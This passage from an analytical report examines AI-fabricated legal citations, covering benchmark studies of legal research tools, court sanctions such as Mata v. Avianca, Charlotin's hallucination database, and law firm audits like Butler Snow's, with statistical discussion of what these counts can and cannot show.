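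The three authorities the judges questioned were real, but the quotations attributed to them were not. The main brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In the other case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court had set aside an increase because of how the trial court had counted participants, an issue that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. Howe admitted that AI had produced the errors and that he had not checked the draft properly.

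The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. It also cited Magesh and colleagues in warning that lawyers must understand how even a trusted provider's tool can go wrong.

*Farris* shows that a product connected to a legal database can still produce fabricated quotations. The court did not establish whether CoCounsel had searched Westlaw for these cases or generated text about them without searching, so it is unclear which step failed. In *Beyond Chatbots*, Thomson Reuters promises that every output of the current product, CoCounsel Legal, is "traceable to verifiable sources". The cases in Howe's briefs were also traceable, and the judges found the errors by tracing them.

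Others have reported the same problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a 2025 study of public defenders, one lawyer said Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite cases that do not stand for the stated principle. Demir mentions an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These reports cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many sound filings lawyers prepared with the same tools. Afane and colleagues note that most reported court incidents have involved general chatbots.

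### Why the studies seem to disagree

Legal research tools look unreliable in the Stanford studies but better than lawyers in the Vals AI study. Williams notes that the field changes quickly and such studies are slow to appear. The three studies also used different questions and grading methods.

| | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI, October 2025 | Afane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tested March to May 2024 | Tested July 2025 | Published March 2026 |
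| Questions | 202, chosen to be challenging | 200 from law firms, with hints on where to look | 1,647 on one subject in 50 states |
| Marking | One false statement makes an answer a hallucination | Partial credit | Right or wrong |
| Comparison | GPT-4 without search | Lawyers and ChatGPT with search | Other research systems |

The same answer can look good or bad depending on how it is marked. Suppose an answer is correct and clearly written, and cites some of the right authorities but also one that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues would call it a hallucination. Under the Vals AI rules, it could receive full marks for accuracy (50%) and presentation (10%) and one point out of three for its authorities (13%), for a total of 73%, which is above the lawyers' average.

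Vals AI's accuracy scores also give partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. Graders gave an answer three points if it was correct, two if it had minor errors, one if it had serious errors and none if it was wrong. A product would score 80% if a fifth of its answers were wrong and the rest correct, or if every answer reached the right conclusion but 60% contained minor errors. A law firm would need to check the two products very differently.

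The results also depend on which chatbot the specialised products are compared with. In 2024, Lexis+ AI easily beat GPT-4 without search. In 2025, the specialised products were no more accurate than ChatGPT with web search. Both results fit the idea that much of the benefit comes from searching, which general chatbots can now do too. The specialised products were better at citing authorities, which suggests that a good legal database still helps.

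Magesh and colleagues did not have lawyers answer their 202 questions, so their study cannot show whether the tools were less accurate than the people using them. Lawyers make mistakes too, as the gaps in the government survey show. A hallucination rate of 17% would be alarming if careful lawyers made comparable errors in 2% of their answers, but much less so if they made them in 15%. None of these studies measured how often lawyers make such errors.

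## What court sanctions over fabricated citations show

The studies of research tools used questions that researchers and law firms had chosen, whereas court decisions describe what happened when people relied on AI in real disputes. Most American lawyers first heard about AI-fabricated citations through *Mata v. Avianca*.

### From a knee injury to a $5,000 penalty

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all in state courts, and could not appear in the federal court to which Avianca had moved the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response under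 penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked the style and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited, as Castel (2023) recounts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

Schwartz had used ChatGPT for the research. The lawyers explained that their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to the *Mata* entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

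On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a lawsuit over a man's death and becomes a complaint by a passenger who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Its docket number belonged to another case, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

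Schwartz testified that he could not find the full *Varghese* opinion. He assumed that ChatGPT had a source he could not reach, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up." The lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May. In June Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and added that the record "would look quite different" if they had told the truth in March or April.

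Castel attached *Varghese* to his decision as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded the text of *Varghese* into their databases, with links to the cases it cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they had replaced the text with an image.

*Mata* is a poor example of a model passing the bar exam and then failing in practice, because LoDuca filed the brief 13 days before OpenAI launched GPT-4. Earlier OpenAI models had done badly on bar exam questions, so a lawyer who trusted those scores would have had reason not to use ChatGPT for a brief. Only the excerpts filed in April came late enough for GPT-4 to have written them.

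### How the database grew

Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023, before *Mata*, over a submission he had written with ChatGPT. Nobody systematically counted such decisions until April 2025, when Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches data analysis to law students, noticed how little data there was on hallucinations and began to collect decisions.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
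|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| Autumn 2026 | More than 2,293 | Williams |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

About 90% of the first 712 court decisions involving AI hallucinations date from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Growth seems to be slowing. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin, who tracks the cases, largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

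It is too early to be sure of the decline. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 cases between 29 December and 23 November. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, about 230 of the new entries must be older decisions that Charlotin found late, equal to a third of the 712 he had at the end of 2025. If late finds also raised the third quarter's figure by a third, it would reach 500, and there would be no decline.

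To qualify for the database, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some cases in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, so an entry doesn't always mean that AI was responsible. It doesn't always mean that the court punished anyone either, because entries include warnings and orders to explain an error, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

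Sometimes nobody can establish where a false citation came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court referred her for possible discipline without deciding where the cases came from. An incident tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case under generative AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

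Other counts differ, especially for state courts. In early June 2026, Charlotin's collection had about 720 American federal cases and 340 state cases. UNC Law Library found warnings about suspected hallucinations on 673 federal and 216 state or territorial cases in Lexis, and on 645 federal and 152 state or territorial cases in Westlaw. The federal totals are fairly close, but Charlotin's state total is more than twice Westlaw's, so any one collection probably misses many state decisions.

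Most entries involve people without a lawyer. When Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Lee provisionally attributes 64% of them to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers, but warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

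Self-represented litigants seem over-represented in the American entries. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. That is still far below 59%, but the comparison can't show whether these litigants use AI more often, check its output less or get caught more.

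### Which lawyers appear in the cases

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, studied the lawyers in the database for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* She downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025, removed those involving self-represented litigants and read the court orders in the remaining 114 cases. She then looked up the size of each law firm, and sometimes guessed that a lawyer with no website practised alone.

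The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half (65) were solo practices, and another 40% (51) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer whom courts faulted four times within 30 days.

The 90% figure alone doesn't prove that small firms are more careless or at greater risk. Pfefferkorn also describes the American legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". To compare risks, one would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes. Small firms may well be at greater risk, since they have fewer people to check a brief and less money for research databases.

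The court orders named a tool in 34 of the 114 cases, or 30%. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Claude in five, Microsoft Copilot in four, and Google Gemini and Lexis's AI tools in three each. Some cases involved several tools. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in a smaller share, 117 of 587 lawyer entries, or 20%. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

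ChatGPT may lead simply because it has the most users, so its lead is weak evidence about its error rate. The named tools may also not be typical, since courts often depend on what the lawyer admits.

### What courts do to the lawyers

Penalties range from a mild reminder to the end of a career. One appeals court only told a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of Judge Hamilton, who wanted sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* harshly criticizes that outcome. The table shows some of the heavier penalties of 2026, from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* and from Vaquill.

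| Case | Court | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit | $15,000 for each lawyer, double costs and over $30,000 of the opponents' legal fees |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Northern Alabama | Three-month suspension from practice in the district, removal from the case and over $47,000 in fees |
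| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* | Southern Alabama | Over $55,000 in fees, a reprimand and a recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Oregon | About $110,000 in fines and fees, and dismissal of the clients' claims |

These cases are not typical. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000. It found a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 entries.

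The largest sums are mostly the other side's legal fees. In *Couvrette*, the fine was $15,500, and fees made up the rest. Bloomberg Government explains that opposing lawyers have learned to ask for payment for time spent on AI errors. A bigger award may therefore mean the opponent charged more or had more work to do, not that the AI made worse mistakes.

Penalties also depend heavily on what the lawyer does after the error is discovered. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the court treated this as a cover-up.

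The Ohio Supreme Court's decision of 24 November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell how much AI use contributed to a sanction. Arleesha Wilson had cited four non-existent cases in a federal lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When the court ordered her to produce them, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. She admitted using AI only when a judge questioned her, and the court ordered her to pay $7,500. The Ohio Supreme Court then suspended her indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). But the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so she might have been suspended even if she had never used AI.

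Penalties have probably risen partly because judges no longer accept ignorance as an excuse. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000. By February 2026 the Fifth Circuit had pointed to the many news stories, courses and court warnings about hallucinations (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

### From invented cases to false quotations

The errors have also changed. The Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher* that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Such errors also appeared in *Mata*, where Charlotin's entry lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten fabricated ones. But they may make up a growing share of the total as tools gain access to search and more lawyers at least check that a case exists.

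A lawyer who corrects a false quotation carelessly can leave the error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case decided on 13 November 2026, in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had already adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him, but not the firm, to pay $2,500.

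This shift makes the apparent fall in cases during 2026 harder to interpret. Misgrounded citations are harder to spot than invented cases, so courts could write about fewer AI errors even if lawyers file just as many.

### Why the count does not give an error rate

An AI error enters Charlotin's database only after it has passed through several steps. The number of recorded decisions is roughly

N = A × e × u × n × w

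where

- A is the number of filings that people draft with AI;
- e is the share of those drafts that contain a false citation or quotation;
- u is the share of faulty drafts that someone files uncorrected;
- n is the share of faulty filings in which an opponent or judge notices the error;
- w is the share of noticed errors that a court writes about in a decision Charlotin finds.

Each share applies only to the filings that reach that step, so the steps need not be independent. The formula does assume one faulty filing per decision, which is not always true. Charlotin observes only N, and very different values of the other terms can produce the same N. The table assumes a million AI-assisted filings.

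| Scenario | e | u | n | w | Faulty filings | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careless users | 1% | 20% | 80% | 62.5% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Inaccurate tool, careful users | 20% | 1% | 80% | 62.5% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Inaccurate tool, careless users, inattentive courts | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The database would look the same whether the tool's error rate were 1% or 20%, and whether there were 2,000 or 100,000 faulty filings. A rate of 20% per draft is plausible, since it is close to the earlier estimate for 20-citation briefs written with the best version of GPT-4o.

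Some errors probably go unnoticed, because judges and opposing parties can both miss them. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on apparently fake cases. An appeals court later vacated it, according to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court sanctioned one party about $10,000 for hallucinated citations but refused to award the opponent legal fees because the opponent should have caught the fake citations.

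Some people notice a false citation but never create a public record of it. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article by the legal software company Clio, describes a lawyer who privately warned her opponent about the false citations in his brief. He threatened her with sanctions, then refiled a corrected version about a week later. If the judge never wrote about the incident, Charlotin could not have counted it.

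### The search for a denominator

Any rate calculated from this count depends heavily on the denominator. Clio divided about 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023. It acknowledged that many hallucinations go uncaught and that most filings in the total may not have involved AI.

UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases with AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. For comparison, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that 633,000 civil cases were pending in federal courts in 2025.

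An estimate of how many filings involve AI would be better still. Williams cites a study by Shah and Levy that ran a detector on a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. The detector flagged text as AI-generated in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. *The New Pro Se* reached a broadly similar figure, 13.9%, by a different method. It looked for stylistic signs of AI in complaints that self-represented plaintiffs had written without a standard form, in civil rights and some other cases, then subtracted the share that would have been flagged before generative AI existed.

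| Recorded cases | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 955 | 200 million filings in American cases since 2023 | 1 in 209,000 |
| 955 | 40 million American cases since 2023 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 367 | 633,000 pending federal civil cases | 1 in 1,700 |
| 367 | 18% of those federal cases | 1 in 310 |

The highest rate is almost 700 times the lowest, and none of these rates measures how often a tool makes errors. The last rate is especially rough because it applies a share from 2026 to cases pending in 2025, many of which began before AI use was common. Complaints are also a poor guide to briefs, because a complaint mainly sets out facts and claims, while a brief argues from earlier cases and so contains far more citations that could be wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how many briefs people draft with AI.

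*The New Pro Se* adds that the flagged complaints contained more citations than others and that courts were more likely to dismiss them. First-time plaintiffs were more likely to file the flagged complaints, and some may have brought weak cases that they would not otherwise have brought, so the dismissals do not show that AI made the complaints worse.

### Who is to blame

Many lawyers and judges treat these cases as human failures. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that "the fault lies with legal practitioners", not with AI's tendency to make mistakes. *Mata* supports this view. LoDuca read none of the cases, and Schwartz kept citing *Varghese* after he had failed to find it. Schwartz could have prevented the affair by looking up each citation, whichever model he used. By 2026 lawyers had had three years of warnings, and some repeated the mistake after a court caught them.

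This view also fits the duty that comes with signing a brief, which would mean little if lawyers could blame an unreliable tool. Most people who use AI at work presumably avoid such disasters. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that in one summer 2026 survey, 96% of law firms' summer associates, usually law students, said they used AI at work. Vendors tend to agree that users are responsible. Thomson Reuters calls such errors "easily avoidable" for people who verify their material, though it sells legal AI and has an interest in saying so.

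The case against the tools starts with the fact that lawyers were overworked and sometimes careless long before ChatGPT, yet Liu and colleagues note that hallucinated citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. A tired lawyer in 2015 might have misread a case or copied an old citation without checking it, but was very unlikely to invent ten opinions. A product that gives convincing false authorities to people trying to save time makes them more likely to skip checking, and makes skipping it more harmful.

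Vendors also encouraged people to trust their products. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports Charlotin's finding, from a review of legal AI companies' marketing, that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backed down, at least implicitly. Choosing a specialised tool does not always protect lawyers from fabricated citations. An in-house platform at the law firm Morgan & Morgan invented eight cases that ended up in court filings in Wyoming. *Leiske* shows that a policy and training are not enough to prevent them either.

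Blaming users is hardest to justify when they have no lawyer. Many American court opinions are available only through paid databases, so a self-represented litigant may have no practical way to read a case that a chatbot cites.

Both explanations can be true of the same filing, because the tool creates the error and the user fails to catch it. In the formula, the tool largely determines e, and the user largely determines u. A sanction establishes that one person failed to check one filing adequately. It does not show how often the tool errs or how often other users catch its errors, so the total number of sanctions does not show how much of the blame belongs to the tool and how much to users. Even a real decline in cases would not show this, since better models, more careful lawyers or less noticeable errors could each cause it.

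Finding the most helpful change matters more for preventing errors than deciding who deserves the blame. Halving either e or u would halve the number of faulty filings if the other stayed the same. But it might not, because people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking.

### Why the tools' exam scores are usually unknown

Court records lack the data for the ideal test of bar exam scores, which would compare the number of faulty filings per thousand across models with different scores. Four in five lawyer entries do not name a tool, and an entry that names "ChatGPT" could refer to GPT-3.5, which failed the simulated exam, GPT-4, which passed it, or any of several later models. A label such as "Westlaw" is even less specific, since vendors can change the model behind a product without changing its name. Few newer models have a published UBE score, and nobody knows how many filings people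 have drafted with each model.

*Mata* is unusual because the dates rule out GPT-4 for the original brief. In later cases, the dates only suggest which model was used. By mid-2024 the free version of ChatGPT included GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and about 90% of the first 712 decisions on fabricated citations date from 2025. Many of the people in those cases had therefore probably used a model that could pass the bar exam. If so, models that could pass the exam still invented cases that ended up in court filings, but the record cannot show whether models with higher scores led to fewer invented cases per filing.

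## What law firms found when they audited filings and tools

Court records of AI errors include only the false citations that someone noticed. An audit can find others because the auditors check every citation in a set of filings. The best-documented audit came after three lawyers at Butler Snow, a national firm with more than 400 lawyers, put their names to motions that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The motions were filed in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit over conditions in Alabama's prisons.

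### How the citations got past three lawyers

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, a former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama lists five false citations in the motions. The Westlaw number given for one of them, *Wilson v. Jackson*, belongs to a maritime injury case.

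William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that, for the first motion, Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support a point he already considered well established and added them without looking them up. He did much the same with the second. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors but did not normally check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion. He looked mostly at the facts and headings of the second, replied within about 15 minutes, and assumed that whoever adds a citation has checked it.

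The firm had warned its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look well researched and still be wrong. Its policy required them to get written permission to use such tools for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves knew the policy and ignored it. The firm did not yet require a review of every citation, a step it planned only later, so nobody else was likely to find out before filing. Johnson's lawyers spotted the problem about a week after the first motion. Judge Anna Manasco then searched for the cases herself and found none.

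### What the auditors checked

Butler Snow first ran a small check, which included nine filings from three other cases, and found nothing similar. It widened the search after a court hearing on 21 May. Butler Snow (2025) reported that its lawyers had reviewed every filing since April 2023 by the three lawyers and two colleagues whose names also appeared on the motions. The review covered all of Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them, and included 52 dockets (case files), 40 of which contained substantive citations. The reviewers found no more AI hallucinations.

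Butler Snow also paid another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the same 40 dockets independently. A team that included 28 lawyers verified more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no fabricated citations and no real source cited for a claim it did not support. Butler Snow submitted both sets of results to the court 12 days after the hearing.

The two reviews used different definitions of error. Butler Snow's reviewers left out false statements of law that looked like human error, which required some guesswork because human and AI errors can look alike. In *Ringer v. Bank of America Response to Order* (2025), for example, a lawyer whose brief contained citation errors swore that nobody had used generative AI to research or draft it. Morgan Lewis's test counted errors regardless of their cause, so its result is more informative. But the test's lead lawyer described misgrounded citations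 as citations to sources irrelevant to the point, so the test might have missed relevant cases that a brief overstated. Neither review was designed to find omissions, such as a failure to cite a controlling case.

Butler Snow was waiting to hear whether the court would punish it, so it had an interest in a clean result. But the Morgan Lewis partner in charge swore to the findings, and Johnson's lawyers could have looked up the same citations.

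### How the court used the result

Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to send her decision to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases. She considered fines too weak, since lawyers kept filing fake citations despite them. Rule 11 did not apply because it exempts motions about the exchange of evidence, so she relied on the court's inherent power, which required her to find conduct tantamount to bad faith.

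Because of the audit's result, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama did not suspend the three lawyers from practising there. Judge Manasco concluded that other courts and clients did not need the protection a suspension would have given them. She released the firm itself mainly because it had tried to prevent such errors and had responded thoroughly.

Butler Snow also pointed out that real cases supported the points in the motions. Manasco attributed this to luck and did not reduce the sanctions. She reasoned that leniency would tempt lawyers who were sure of the law to rely on unverified AI.

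She had to determine whether these lawyers had filed other false citations in her district, and the audit suited that question. The auditors had checked all the relevant filings, not a sample, so the answer could be wrong only if they had missed something. The result is much harder to apply to other lawyers or to AI tools.

### What zero errors can prove

Finding no false citations among 2,400 doesn't show that similar lawyers never file any. Suppose each citation has the same probability p of being false, independently of the others. The chance of finding none among n citations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

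(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were above this limit, a clean audit would have been less than 5% likely. The limit depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit | Number checked | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 2,400 | 0.125% |
| Filings | 330 | 0.9% |
| Dockets | 40 | 7% |
| Lawyers | 5 | 45% |

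The last two rows use the exact equation, since the approximation is poor for small numbers.

The limit in the first row is too low because false citations cluster. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, one lawyer added all five false citations to two motions filed five days apart. A standard correction divides the number of citations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number per filing (here about 7.3) and ρ measures how alike the citations in a filing are. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,400 citations provide as much information as about 580 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.5%. If the citations in each filing are either all true or all false, ρ is 1 and the limit is 0.9%, the same as the limit for filings.

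The result is even harder to generalise because the filings are clustered by lawyer. Whether a brief contains invented cases depends largely on whether its author pastes in chatbot output without checking it, and the audit covered only five lawyers. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the firm's other lawyers and even weaker evidence about the profession.

Counting the two faulty motions gives an error rate of about two bad filings in 330, or 0.6%, and leaving them out gives zero. The 0.6% figure is probably too high for similar lawyers, because the firm audited this group after those two motions had gone wrong. Zero is too low even for this group, because it leaves out two known errors.

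### Why the audit gives no error rate for AI

All five lawyers swore they had never used a public chatbot to find citations for any other court filing. If so, none of the 2,400 citations came from ChatGPT or a similar program, and the audit mostly measured how well the lawyers worked without one. The statements did not cover Westlaw's CoCounsel, which Butler Snow had offered its lawyers since January 2025. Some of the filings may have involved AI, but nobody reported how many.

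The next table shows how that number changes the upper limit, which is the highest plausible share of AI-assisted filings with a false citation, assuming the filings are independent.

| AI-assisted filings among the 330 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 0 | No limit |

In the study that Williams cites, a detector flagged 18% of federal complaints from 2026 as AI-generated. At that rate, sixty of the audited filings would be AI-generated. The true number is probably much lower, because most of the audited filings date from earlier years, when fewer people used AI.

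Even if the number were known, the limit would apply to filings that lawyers could already have corrected, so a clean audit could mean that the tool made no mistakes or that lawyers removed them all. The two faulty motions do not show an error rate either, since ChatGPT may also have given Reeves real cases that he did not use.

The audit may be more useful as a baseline for lawyers. If the sworn statements are true, it suggests that lawyers who work without chatbots very rarely cite nonexistent cases. Even the cautious upper limit of 0.9% is lower than the error rates in the drafting tests by Liu and colleagues, where the best version of GPT-4o got 1.23% of its citations wrong and GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong. The comparison somewhat favors the lawyers, because their filings were finished work and the models' drafts were unedited.

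### Other safeguards that failed

Butler Snow's policy was not unusually weak. The table compares it with the safeguards in two cases from 2026.

| | Butler Snow | Sullivan & Cromwell | *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | AI policy and supervising lawyers | Tracked training, AI policy and citation review | Local lawyers who co-signed filings |
| Where it broke | Nobody looked up the added cases | Someone ignored the policy, and the review missed the errors | The co-signers let false citations through |
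| How it came to light | Opposing lawyers noticed | Opposing lawyers noticed | The judge questioned both sides |
| What else turned up | No more false citations in 330 filings | No more AI errors, but many other mistakes | Errors in three filings, from both sides |

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, had the most elaborate system of the three. Its lawyers cannot use generative AI until they complete two training modules, which teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its manual tells them to check every AI-generated citation independently. A separate policy requires a review of legal citations, whoever wrote them.

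On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, in a letter filed in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), the firm admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Its lawyers had not followed its AI policy, and its citation review had missed both the AI errors and others that seemed to be at least partly human. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, had pointed out the problem.

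Boies Schiller had itself missed similar errors in a lawsuit against Amazon, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). A lawyer at another firm working with Boies Schiller had used AI, and Boies Schiller did not catch the hallucinated material. Its lawyers had apologised for the errors earlier that year.

*Withers* was a dispute over a lawyer's fees in which each side had one lawyer from Mississippi and one from outside it. The out-of-state lawyers needed local sponsors to appear in the federal court there, according to FindLaw. All four lawyers signed filings that cited non-existent cases. A local lawyer's signature gives the court a second person to hold responsible, but it prevents errors only if that person reads the cases. Judge Sharion Aycock faulted the lawyers for "blindly relying on technology", according to Mississippi Free Press'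 *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she removed all four from the case, fined them a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from practising in the district for two years.

Gordon Rees, another large American firm, had similar trouble in 2025, when one of its lawyers filed false citations in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy case. The firm apologised, paid more than $55,000 towards other parties' legal fees and introduced a policy on checking citations. Opponents have since accused it of further AI errors, though their accusations are weaker evidence than its admission in the hospital case. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that Richards Layton & Finger also apologised for a filing with AI errors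 in Delaware, then asked the court not to impose sanctions.

In *When AI Policies Fail*, Artigliere (2025), a retired judge, concludes from *Johnson v. Dunn* that even the best policies are useless unless individual lawyers take responsibility. Artigliere is right that a written rule cannot check a citation. But these cases are poor evidence that policies don't work, because bad briefs that a policy stops never reach court. To find out whether policies work, researchers would have to compare error rates at firms with and without a given safeguard.

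The failures also call for different remedies. At Butler Snow, nobody looked up the new citations. A mandatory check before filing would probably have caught them, and Manasco thought even a spot check would have. Sullivan & Cromwell already had a citation review, but it missed the errors, so finding out why would help more there than adding another rule.

### The mistakes that people made

Sullivan & Cromwell's later review is unusual because the firm published the human errors too. The list attached to its letter has 42 entries. Half correct the emergency motion, and the other half correct five other documents in which, according to the firm, AI had caused no errors. By the firm's account, then, people made the mistakes in at least half of the entries.

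The errors in the motion are more serious than those in the other documents. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors*, writes that some of the corrections to the motion replace or remove authorities that AI seems to have invented. Most of the errors in the other documents are small, such as wrong paragraph numbers, though a more substantial one confuses a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule. Counting entries also understates the problems in the motion, because a single entry can correct a case's volume, page and year.

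It can be hard to tell whether a person or an AI made an error. One of the five documents gave the wrong subtitles for two reports on forced labour in online scam operations. A language model or a person working from memory could easily make that mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter said the firm did not believe AI had caused the errors in these documents, but it did not explain how the firm had reached that conclusion.

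These findings make it harder to compare lawyers with AI. Human citation errors seem to be common even at an elite firm, though most would not mislead a judge about the law. An audit that counts every wrong page number will make lawyers look careless, while one like Morgan Lewis's, which counts only invented authorities and sources that do not support the point, may make them look almost perfect. A fair comparison would use the same definition of an error for both lawyers and AI, and grade errors by how much harm they could do.

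### Law firms' own tests of AI tools

Some firms have tested AI tools and published the results. Linklaters, a London firm, published its *LinksAI English law benchmark* in 2025. The test has 50 questions from ten areas of law, of the kind a specialist about two years into practice might answer. Senior lawyers marked each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity.

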